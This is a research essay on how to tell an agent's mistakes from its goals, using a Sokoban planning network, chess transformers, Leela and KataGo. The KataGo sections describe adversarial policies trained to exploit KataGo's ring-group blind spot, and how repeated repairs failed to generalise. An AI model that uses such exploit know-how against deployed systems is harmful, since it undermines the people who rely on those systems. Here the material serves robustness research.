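The plan therefore consists mostly of routes for the boxes. The gap between 49.3% and 82.5% arises largely because the network tends not to carry out an edited push that would obviously get a box stuck. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. An agent with a goal and a revisable plan should behave this way, which is the best reason to try planning-based error models on this network.

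Other evidence on prediction is less favourable. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a second network to predict all of a Sokoban agent's next five actions. When the agent was MuZero, which searches explicitly, access to its search results raised accuracy from 40% to 87%. A DRC's hidden state helped only moderately, about as much as the hidden state of an agent that does not plan. But Chung and colleagues' DRC may not have finished learning to plan. They trained their agents for only 25 million steps, and in Taufeeque and colleagues' network most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared over the first 70 million.

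### What extra time does

Under a limited-lookahead model, an agent should make fewer mistakes when it has more time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with thinking steps, in which the network receives the same picture of the board again and its action has no effect. Six thinking steps at the start raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. The network solved 6.9% of levels only with the extra time and 2.2% only without it. On 19% of levels, it succeeded either way but earned more reward with the extra time, compared with 5% where it earned less.

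The mistakes that disappear with thinking time are also of the expected kind. On levels that the network solves only with thinking time, it puts its first box on a target about four steps too early when it has none. In one such level, it first pushes one box a square to the right, then blocks the way for a third box while trying to bring a second to its target. After six thinking steps, it starts with the second box, which leaves room for the other two. *Pacing outside the box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the network as "greedy by default".

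This is better evidence for limited planning than anything in the benchmark data, because the researchers changed only the available time. However, it does not show that the network looks a fixed number of moves ahead, as in the lookahead model suggested by the effective horizon. The network's plans can run to 50 moves, but at the start of a level they are unfinished and partly wrong.

Several results also conflict with the idea that the network runs an ordinary search and stops too soon. Taufeeque and colleagues solved the same levels with A* search and counted the states it examined. Levels where A* examined more states did not generally need more thinking steps from the network. This rules out a close copy of that search but not every search, because their A* estimated the remaining distance very crudely, by adding up each box's distance to its nearest target. With better estimates, different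 levels would be hard for A*.

The benefit of thinking also stops growing, and the solve rate falls slightly beyond 16 steps. The network solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps but fails it with 32 or more. This is probably because it rarely had such long pauses in training, so its hidden state drifts away from the states that occurred there. In the latent inference budget model of Jacob and colleagues, by contrast, a larger budget gives a better answer or the same one.

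More thinking time does not fix some failures. The researchers built zig-zag levels, which are long but involve no difficult decisions because the agent only has to push boxes along a winding corridor. The network solved these levels up to a size of 15 by 15 squares and failed at 16 by 16, however many thinking steps it had. For boards larger than those in training, the researchers had to replace the network's final layers with a simpler readout, which agreed with the original on about 78% of moves. On one level of normal size, the network puts one box on a target, takes it off, puts another box on the same target, and repeats this indefinitely. Such cases are rare, but a budget fitted to other levels would not predict them.

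Taufeeque and colleagues also looked for signs that the network assigns values to several plans and picks the best. A probe could predict the network's estimate of total future reward from its hidden state almost perfectly, but probably only by counting the squares in the plan. They found no values attached to competing plans, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search in this way. Work from 2025 somewhat revises this conclusion.

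### Pacing

The network sometimes walks in a small circle before it has pushed any boxes. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They call this pacing and argue that it gives the network more time before a push it cannot undo, even though each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the cycle moves no boxes.

The plan is worse than usual when a cycle begins. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without one. The score then rose faster during cycles, by 0.96 percentage points per step against 0.60 outside them, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step instead of 1.37. These figures fit the explanation, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers matched the steps by time and not by the quality of the plan. A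 poor plan has more room to improve whatever the agent is doing.

Their experiments are more convincing. In the first, they trained new networks that could also stand still. The penalty for a move was 0.1, as before, and the penalty for standing still varied by network between 0.05 and 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the networks did so, while the total number of steps spent on cycles and standing still stayed roughly constant. The networks apparently needed a certain amount of delay and used whichever form had the lowest penalty. The comparison is imperfect because the share of levels solved also varied, between 60% and 70%.

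In the second experiment, the original network received six free thinking steps at the start of each level, and about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. In the third, the researchers waited until the network was about to begin a cycle and gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, which is as long as a typical solution. In those levels, standing still served the network as well as walking in a circle.

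Some cycles do not have this function. On a hand-made level with two equally good routes, the network took three steps to the right, then turned back and went left, which looks more like a change of plan. Once a level has become unsolvable, the network walks in circles until time runs out. A probe trained to detect whether the network is in a cycle reached an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering "yes", so the network does not seem to represent that it is pacing. Training rewarded delay when the plan was poor, which could produce the habit without any internal decision to stop and think.

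### Two readings of a four-step cycle

Suppose the agent stands on open floor and the box it needs is up and to the left. It walks right, down, left and up, which brings it back to where it started and loses 0.4 in total. Each of the first two moves loses 0.2, because it takes the agent a step away from the box and needs another step to undo. The last two moves lose nothing, because they are correct from where the agent then stands.

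An observer with a noise model must treat the first two moves as slips. With β at 1, a loss of 0.2 hardly matters, and the model predicts that the agent will step away from the box 45% of the time. Modeling an agent that usually walks straight requires a much higher β. With β at 20, the predicted rate falls to 1.8%, so two such steps in a row have a probability of about 1 in 3,100. An observer who sees many cycles must lower β. The model then predicts aimless steps throughout the level, but most of the network's cycles come at the beginning.

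The noise model also temporarily misleads the observer about the goal. If a second box lies down and to the right, the first two moves favour it by e⁸, or about 3,000 to 1. The two moves back cancel this completely. Over any closed loop, the losses add up to 0.1 per step whichever box the agent wants, so the finished cycle doesn't favour either box. It is evidence against all goals that penalise steps, and for goals such as wandering around.

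Now suppose the observer assumes that the agent pays for time to plan. Such an agent should wait as long as

Δp × L > c

where Δp is how much the waiting lowers the chance of a fatal push, L is what a fatal push would lose, and c is the cost of waiting. If the level becomes unsolvable, the agent loses at least 11 points, namely 10 for finishing and 1 for the last box. A cycle that costs 0.4 is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than 0.4/11, or 3.6 percentage points. The real threshold was higher, because training discounted future rewards by 3% per step and waiting delays all of them. For a level that is 30 steps from its end and already likely to be solved, the threshold would be somewhere above 10 points.

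On this reading, a cycle shows that the agent's plan is unfinished and that the agent has a lot to lose. If the observer could estimate that a pause lowers the risk by 10 points, he could infer that the agent values finishing at 4 or more, ignoring discounting. The cycle's steps are therefore evidence for the goal, although the noise model treats them as evidence against it.

The two models also predict different behavior when the agent is given extra time to think. Under the noise model, it should pace as often as before, since its Q-values haven't changed. If the agent was pacing to gain time, it should pace less, and it does. Jacob and colleagues' model would need an extension to represent such pacing, because its agent receives a budget and has no action that increases it.

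### How the network builds its plan

If the network runs a search, an observer could in principle use that search as the error model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to watch plans form in a DRC(3,3) that they had trained separately. The network extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandoned routes that turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel bidirectional search.

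They also made the network take a worse route. In 200 levels the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and in another 200 it could push a box along a short or a long path. Edits to the last layer made the network take the long path in 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second. Random edits of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The levels were simple and designed for this test, so these figures are not directly comparable with those Taufeeque and colleagues obtained on hard levels.

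Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the procedure from the weights of the 2024 network. They found that single channels of the hidden state hold the plan. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. The network then builds a route as follows:

1. It marks the first squares of possible routes next to the boxes and the targets.
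2. It extends each route by one square at a time, and continues straight ahead more readily than it turns.
3. Where a route hits a wall, a negative number appears and spreads back along the route, which weakens it and lets an alternative grow.
4. Where two routes would push a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left.

The last step is a comparison between plans, which the researchers had not found in 2024. It favors the plan that is completed first, even if that plan is longer. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this with a level in which one route to the target was 7 squares long and the other 13. They set the network's hidden state so that it already contained all but two squares of each route. The network took the longer route. When the longer route was missing three squares, the network took the shorter one. It normally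 prefers short routes because they are usually completed first, although its training reward penalized every step.

This also explains the zig-zag levels. The numbers that represent a route fade as the route gets longer, and on a very large board they faded to nothing after 10 to 15 squares. When the researchers multiplied certain weights by 1.2, the network solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25. Before that change, the signal was too weak over long distances, and more thinking time could not strengthen it.

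An observer could turn these findings into an error model. For each candidate goal, the model would grow routes from both ends for some number of rounds, let them fade with distance, and have the agent follow whichever route joined up first. It would predict mistakes such as choosing a long straight route over a shorter one with many turns. The observer could test the model by using it early in a level to predict which target each box will end up on, then checking where the boxes go. Neither team tried this, because they set out to explain the network, not to infer goals from its moves.

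Such a model should apply to more than one network, at least within this family. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks they trained from different starting weights. The number of rounds per move would be harder to estimate. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compares Sokoban networks of different depths and finds that shallower ones plan less within each step but catch up over the next few steps by continuing the computation. An observer who fitted a planning budget to the opening moves would get different estimates for two networks that play similarly afterwards.

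The copy would also be incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. They also report that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes makes the network choose a different plan for no reason related to solving the level.

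## A chess network that plays without search

The Sokoban network builds its plan over many rounds of computation and carries it from one move to the next. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network with much less capacity to form a plan. It is a 270-million-weight transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It takes a position and a possible move as input, estimates how good the move is, and keeps nothing for the next turn. It is a clear case of an amortized policy because it never plays out the moves that could follow.

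The network's mistakes are easier to trace than most because Ruoss and colleagues published the input format, the training labels and the rule that turns estimates into moves.

### From Stockfish's values to a move

The training data come from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through huge numbers of continuations, spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion values. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and a standard formula converts a score of c centipawns into a win percentage:

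win % = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × c))

A player who is one pawn ahead gets 59%, and one who is five pawns ahead gets 86%.

The researchers then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 points wide, and trained the network to predict which bin a move's value falls into. For each move, the network outputs a probability pᵢ for every bin i. The estimated value of the move is the average over the bins, where zᵢ is the win percentage of bin i:

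Q̂(s, a) = Σᵢ pᵢ(s, a) × zᵢ

The network plays the legal move with the highest estimate.

Training taught the network only to predict values. The goal of winning comes from the rule that picks the move with the highest predicted value. If an experimenter changed the rule to pick the lowest, the same network with the same misjudgements would play to lose. This would be useful for testing goal inference, because the experimenter could change the goal without changing the errors.

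The table compares the network with its teacher and with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself. Ratings are on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%.

| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Lichess blitz rating against bots | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-weight transformer | no | 2299 | 2299 | 95.4% |
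| Leela, policy network alone | no | 2292 | 2224 | 88.6% |
| Leela with search | yes | 2858 | 2620 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the labels | yes | 2711 | 2713 | 99.8% |

The transformer's two ratings match because Ruoss and colleagues used its Lichess rating to set the tournament scale. The transformer should score about 9% of the points against the engine it imitates. Fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so memorization cannot explain its success with puzzles.

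The network's Lichess blitz rating was 2895 against humans, almost 600 points higher than against bots. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons. Bots play on in lost positions that humans tend to resign, which gives the network time to throw away a win. Humans and bots rarely play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Bots may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably than humans do. They did not test which reason matters most, but the first and third imply that the rating depends on how well the opponent exposes particular weaknesses.

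### A draw that is missing from the input

A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times. The network receives a line of text that gives the placement of the pieces, whose turn it is, the rights to castle and capture en passant, the move number, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. The text leaves out earlier positions, so two games can produce the same text even when the next move would complete a repetition in only one of them. This is an example of perceptual aliasing. The best move may differ between the two games, but the network has to play the same move in both.

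Random noise explains this mistake badly. A repetition in a winning position can lose almost half the value of the game, so if errors were random noise, this one should be rare, and rarest when the agent is furthest ahead. Limited lookahead also explains it badly, because the draw is only one move away and even the shallowest search would find it. A false-belief model fits if the observer assumes that the agent always believes the position is new. But an observer who doesn't know the input format is unlikely to assume this, since the agent itself played half the moves that led to the repetition.

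In a hypothetical winning position, move X would complete a repetition and so is worth 50%, but it would be worth 92% without the history. The alternative, Y, is worth 88%, and the network plays X. With values on a scale from 0 to 1 and β at 10, a noise model predicts that an agent that wants to win would play X only 2.2% of the time. An agent indifferent to the result would play it 50% of the time, so the move favours indifference by about 23 to 1. Three such draws together favour indifference by about 12,000 to 1.

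An observer who knows the input format can replace the state with what the network receives:

P(a | h, g) = P(a | o(h), g)

Here h is the whole game so far and o(h) is the line of text that game produces. The equation holds exactly for this network and has no parameters to fit. X is now worth 92% from the agent's point of view, and an agent that wants to win plays it 60% of the time. Playing X, which looked like strong evidence of indifference, now slightly favours wanting to win, by 1.2 to 1.

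The equation implies that the network's choice of move cannot depend on anything missing from the text, but it does not predict which move the network will choose. The fifty-move rule can help test whether the missing history causes the mistakes. Under this rule, a game is also a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and the input includes that count. An indifferent agent would be equally careless about both rules. If the missing history is the cause, the network should handle the fifty-move rule better, although positions close to that limit were probably rare in training.

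Ruoss and colleagues partly repaired the error with a program that sets a move's value to 50% whenever the move would complete a repetition. The policy should then avoid such a draw when it is winning and accept one when it is losing, as an agent that wants to win would. However, the repair only affects the move that completes the repetition, so an opponent can still steer the network into a position where every alternative to repeating is bad.

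Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size and input format to predict Stockfish's best move directly. It drew 41% of its very fast games on Lichess, compared with 5% of its games in a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish. They attribute the high figure to repetition, which Stockfish can detect and their network cannot, but they do not report how many of the draws came from repetition.

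### Every forced mate has the same label

When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a centipawn score. Ruoss and colleagues labelled every move that forces mate 100%, whether the mate took one move or twenty. An advantage of more than about 13 pawns also falls into the top bin under the conversion formula. Many moves in a completely won position can therefore have the same label, so tiny differences between the network's estimates decide which one it plays.

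In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check, but it chose a different knight check that led to mate in five. The longer mate would have been fine if the network had carried it out, but it keeps no record of its plan between turns and may switch to another. If each move has a 1% chance of throwing away the win, the network wins 97% of the time when the win takes 3 moves and 55% when it takes 60. Switching plans also gives positions more chances to recur, which can lead to the repetition error.

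The labels are correct for a player who makes no mistakes afterwards, because a win in five moves is then as certain as a win in three. A Boltzmann observer makes the same assumption. If the only goal he considers is winning, he gives all the winning moves equal Q-values and sees nothing odd in the network's drift among them until the game ends in a draw. If he also considers goals such as winning quickly, prolonging the game or not caring about the result, the network's play is evidence against winning quickly and for the other two.

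A limited-lookahead model predicts that the agent takes any mate within its search depth and misses some of those beyond it. The labels imply instead that the network can pass over a mate in one if many other moves also win, and that it should find a much longer mate if no other move is nearly as good. The puzzles give this explanation some support, because they usually have a single good move and the network solves 95.4% of them. An agent indifferent to winning would not solve so many. The false belief that comes closest to explaining the network's behavior is "I will play perfectly from here on", but an agent that held it would have to keep believing it however many games it drew.

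An experimenter could test whether the ties cause the drift by retraining the network on labels that give longer mates slightly lower values, with bins narrow enough to separate them. If the ties are the cause, the new network should choose the shorter mates.

Ruoss and colleagues instead used Stockfish to work around the problem. In the network's Lichess games, whenever its five best moves all had values above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, Stockfish chose among them. Those moves were therefore not purely the network's, so an observer could not use them to infer how the network finishes won positions on its own.

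### Tactical mistakes

The remaining errors have no such simple source. Strong players who analysed the games for Ruoss and colleagues said that most of the losses to bots each resulted from a single tactical blunder. In one game, the network took a pawn with its bishop. White advanced another pawn, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen, and captured the bishop on the next move. A search four half-moves deep (two moves by each side) would have found this, and the network regularly solves puzzles that require longer sequences, so the likely cause is approximation error.

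Of the three error models, noise comes closest to describing this network's mistakes. Boltzmann's formula is mathematically equivalent to multiplying each move's value by β, adding a fresh random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and playing the move with the highest total. The network also plays the move with the highest of a set of inaccurate values, but its inaccuracies are the same each time it sees a position. They may look like random noise over many games with few repeated positions, but an opponent who finds a line that beats the network can play it again, a danger that Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge.

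Picking the move with the highest estimate also favours moves whose values the network overestimates. The analysts described its style as aggressive and optimistic, with frequent sacrifices and a preference for moves that set the opponent difficult problems even when they are not objectively best. They inferred this preference from play that includes mistakes. The training labels did not reward difficulty for the opponent. The network's value estimates may be less accurate for sacrifices than for quiet moves, in which case the move with the highest estimate will often be an unsound sacrifice. A researcher could check this by measuring the network's errors against Stockfish's values for both kinds of move.

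A lasting false belief does not explain some of these mistakes well. In one game, the network gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better, while Stockfish rated the opponent's as better. One move later, the network's evaluation agreed with Stockfish's.

### Solutions that Leela finds and does not play

A network without an explicit search could still have learned to look ahead internally. The evidence comes from Leela's policy network, which proposes moves and, used alone, plays about as well as Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that in certain positions the network represents its own later moves and uses them to choose the next one. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the effect up to the seventh move, counting both players' moves.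 The effect was weaker for more distant moves and depended heavily on the type of position, such as which moves went to the same square and whether the sequence ended in checkmate. A single depth k would therefore describe the network poorly, even though it does look ahead. Cruz also cautions that the results cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The network may look ahead and find the correct move but still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the network's internal numbers after each layer into its output stage, which shows what it would play if it stopped there. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that seemed to require looking ahead, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles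 chosen by similar criteria. The network also showed signs of look-ahead on the forgotten puzzles, though these were somewhat weaker than on the solved ones.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Almost half of the solutions ended in checkmate, and about half of those took only two moves. A noise model would not capture this concentration in sacrifices, and an observer using a limited-lookahead model would wrongly infer that the network had not searched far enough. An observer who assumed the moves were not mistakes might conclude that Leela prefers safety to winning.

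Sandmann and colleagues tested whether a general preference for safe moves causes the errors. They altered the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, it solved 92.4%, up from 88.6%, although it now failed some that it had solved before. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

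They also checked whether training had favored this caution. Leela's policy network is trained to match the choices of a search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, so the network's safe moves are errors even by the standard of its training target. The final layer still improves play overall, since a policy that stops one layer earlier has a rating of 1670, compared with 2268 for the full network. The caution that leads to errors in these puzzles therefore probably comes from changes that help in most positions.

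Leela also predicts the result of the game from a given position, and these predictions contradict the explanation that it chose its moves because of a false belief that sacrifices are dangerous. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move it played. The comparison gives this output a one-move advantage, since it evaluates positions that the policy has not yet reached. But a consistent false belief about the danger should still be there one move later.

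The two networks are nearly equal in strength but seem to err in opposite directions. Ruoss and colleagues' transformer sacrifices too readily, and Leela not readily enough. This contrast is tentative because the evidence for the transformer's style is a few experts' impressions. If it holds, a noise model with one β for both would treat them as the same player, and a naive observer would infer that one likes sacrifices and the other dislikes them, although both learned from searches designed to win.

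Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe an even simpler failure in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. In one position, a newer Leela network could checkmate with its next move, but it gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed one of the network's own pawns that played no part in the mate, the probability of the mate rose to 91.7%. It rose almost as much, to 90.6%, when they left the pawn on the board and suppressed the internal feature that detects it. A noise model could explain the first increase, since removing the pawn might have made the other moves worse, but in the second case the true values of the moves had not changed. The researchers trace the mistake to an overestimate of the importance of defence, though only for this position.

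Meanwhile, a related network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) finds the only move that keeps a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side can never break. The number of moves a planner would have to examine is evidently a poor guide to which positions these networks get wrong. With enough search, the complete Leela engine solves the forgotten puzzles, although some blind spots in Go programs remain even when search is added.

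### The same strength in unfamiliar positions

The ideal test would compare a network with a depth-limited engine of equal strength to see whether they fail in the same positions. The closest available evidence comes from tournaments in which Mészáros and colleagues played their network against versions of Stockfish weakened by randomness in their search. The network was 115 rating points stronger than Stockfish level 2 in standard chess, but 124 points weaker in Chess960, which has the same rules of movement and shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start.

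An error model fitted to the standard games, using either β or search depth, would have predicted about the same result in both kinds of game. Thin coverage in the training data explains the drop better, because the engine can search a strange position as well as a familiar one, while the network depends on what it learned from ordinary games. Ruoss and colleagues saw a similar drop in their smallest network, whose rating against bots fell from 2054 to 1539. On Lichess, however, Mészáros and colleagues' network had almost the same rating in both kinds of game (1550 and 1571). They suggest that its human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, but the two ratings come from different groups of opponents and may not be comparable.

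To compare the mistakes themselves, a researcher could limit Stockfish to a search depth at which it matches the network's rating, then test both on the same large set of positions. For each position, the researcher would record how deep a search must go to find the best move and how closely the position resembles the training data. If the network errs like a short search, it should fail more often as the required depth increases, and its failures should overlap with Stockfish's. The Leela results suggest that the network's failures would depend more on whether the best move is a sacrifice, and the Chess960 results suggest that they would depend on how unusual the position is.

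## Go programs with a blind spot that search does not remove

The chess networks choose moves without searching ahead. KataGo, a free Go program that is stronger than any human, combines a network that judges positions with a search that looks ahead. An experimenter can set the amount of search and so test the lookahead model directly, instead of inferring a search budget from the moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. Losing a large group usually loses the game.

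### What a visit is

KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning. KataGo learned both by playing against itself, training the policy to match the results of its search and the value to predict the results of the games.

During play, the search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time, and each addition is a visit. To decide what to add, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest

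V̄ + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

Here V̄ is the network's average value estimate over the positions already examined after that move, p is the policy's probability for the move, n is the move's visit count, N is the visit count of the position before it, and α sets how widely the search explores. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same kind of rule to find the moves that look worst for KataGo. When the visits run out, KataGo generally plays the most visited move. With a single visit there is no search, and KataGo plays from the policy alone.

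Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. More visits should remove mistakes caused by limited lookahead, but mistakes caused by the network can persist because both V̄ and p come from it. If the network rates a doomed group as safe and gives the capturing moves a low probability, the search rarely tries those moves, and most of the values it gets back are wrong until it reaches the capture.

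### An opponent that loses to beginners

Wang and colleagues trained a second network to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This opponent searched ahead using KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This strategy won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search but stopped working once KataGo had 32 visits, so the lookahead model describes the mistake well.

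The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing early, and trained a new opponent. This opponent gets KataGo to form a large group that closes into a ring, then captures the group. KataGo judges these groups to be much safer than they are. The opponent won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 973 of 1,000 games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, without the passing rule. The opponent otherwise plays badly, and ranked as a novice on a public Go server.

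One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on the same server. The expert also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. By contrast, in July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo two games to one (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). That head start is worth about 18 points (*‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, Korea JoongAng Daily). The two results involve different versions of KataGo, but no single level of skill, whether expressed as β or as a search budget, could plausibly explain both.

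### More visits, fewer losses

With a million visits per move, KataGo lost 82% of 50 games to the ring strategy, and with ten million it lost 72% of another 50. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Even this modest improvement may not mean that KataGo detects the danger more often. The opponent predicts KataGo's replies without accounting for its search, so the predictions become less accurate as the search grows. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more.

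To avoid these problems, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost and returned to the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten. It chose a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. This is good evidence that limited lookahead contributes to the mistake. But the games came from an early version of the opponent, which had trained against a KataGo that used little search. In five positions from games where the finished opponent beat KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

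The finished opponent had apparently learned to set longer traps. In its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. But a trap's length is a poor guide to how much search a position needs. In six positions the researchers examined, the capture was only three moves away, yet two needed 50,000 visits, two needed 250,000, one needed 500,000, and one needed more than a million. A board with 150 open points has about 3.3 million sequences of three moves, so in the hardest case the network's guidance did little to reduce the search.

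With unlimited search, KataGo would never make a mistake, so an observer can attribute any mistake to too little lookahead. That explanation is useful only if the same search limit also predicts KataGo's play in other positions, and it does not. An observer who fitted the limit to the ring games would conclude that KataGo hardly looks ahead at all, but its play in ordinary fights suggests that it looks further ahead than any human.

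### Repairs that did not carry over

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its training games from positions with ring-shaped groups. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo searched with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further. It won 47% of games against the updated network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by capturing rings.

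In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this repair and two others. The table shows how often newly trained opponents won with ring strategies. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the same research.

| Network | Visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
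| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| A new transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The opponents differ from one network to another, so the table does not show that KataGo got worse between December and May. In each of the nine rounds of attack and repair, KataGo trained against the latest opponent, and the opponent then trained against the repaired KataGo. With a little search, each repaired version usually beat the opponents it had already met, but the last version still often lost to the last opponent. The rings varied in size, position and contents, in ways that hardly matter to a human defender.

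KataGo and most other strong Go programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu had suggested that information travels round a ring in such a network without any sign of where it started, so the network counts the same empty points repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to play Go to test whether the convolutional design was to blame, and it had the same weakness. They now think the likely cause is training by self-play. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explains that rings are rare in self-play and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them. Similarly thin coverage in training made the chess network weaker in Chess960.

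KataGo has since adopted transformers. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often. It is not yet clear whether they judge rings correctly, and the results of Tseng and colleagues give little reason to expect that a transformer alone would fix the problem.

### An error that nobody had listed

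KataGo makes the same kind of mistake in nearly all of the games, even though the games differ, and independent noise cannot explain that regularity. Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that were almost identical except that only one contained a complete ring. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring. The score changed by at most one point, and the best moves and the safety of every group stayed the same. But many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently. A Boltzmann model predicts about the same error rate in both, because the true values of the moves are about the same. A lookahead model also predicts no difference, because the capture is equally far away.

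A false belief that the group is safe fits much better. In the games KataGo lost, its network usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. An agent sure that its group was safe would sensibly play elsewhere. But after KataGo was trained on some rings, it still misjudged others. This suggests many narrow errors, because correcting a single false belief about rings should have fixed its judgement of all of them.

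The observer would also have had to think of this belief in advance. Go programmers knew of some weaknesses. Networks often misread ladders, long chases across the board that beginners learn early, and KataGo has separate code for them. But Wang and colleagues did not know about the ring weakness until their opponent found it, although KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had studied with it. An explanation missing from the observer's list has a prior of zero, and under Bayes' rule no amount of evidence can raise it.

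Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent that exploits a different blind spot, getting KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo could normally take a stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The December 2023 network lost 91% of games to this strategy at 512 visits, though extra search helped more than it did with rings. Unlike the chess network, which repeated positions because its input left out the history of the game, KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves that the repetition rule forbids. But the developer found that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions. The same shape is harmless in most real games, so the network had little opportunity to learn the exception.

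Training an opponent is one way to find errors that belong on the list. This training took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and each opponent tends to settle on the first weakness it can exploit.

### Telling the error from the goal

Suppose an observer thinks KataGo is equally likely to want to win or to be indifferent to the result. He then sees it fail to save a ring of stones when one move would have saved the ring and won the game. For simplicity, assume KataGo can only save the ring or ignore it, and that an agent that wants to win values these at 1 and 0. With β at 10, such an agent ignores the ring about once in 22,000 times, while an indifferent one does so half the time. One lost ring therefore favours indifference by about 11,000 to 1, and three favour it by more than a trillion to 1.

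An observer with a noise model would correct this conclusion after seeing other games. Each time KataGo saves an ordinary group that decides the game, the evidence favours, by about 2 to 1, the hypothesis that it wants to win, so about 40 such decisions cancel out three lost rings. KataGo has made far more than 40. Korea JoongAng Daily describes how it spent nearly five hours in the second game trying to close the gap left by Shin's head start. The observer would therefore eventually identify the goal correctly, but would still expect KataGo to save the next ring.

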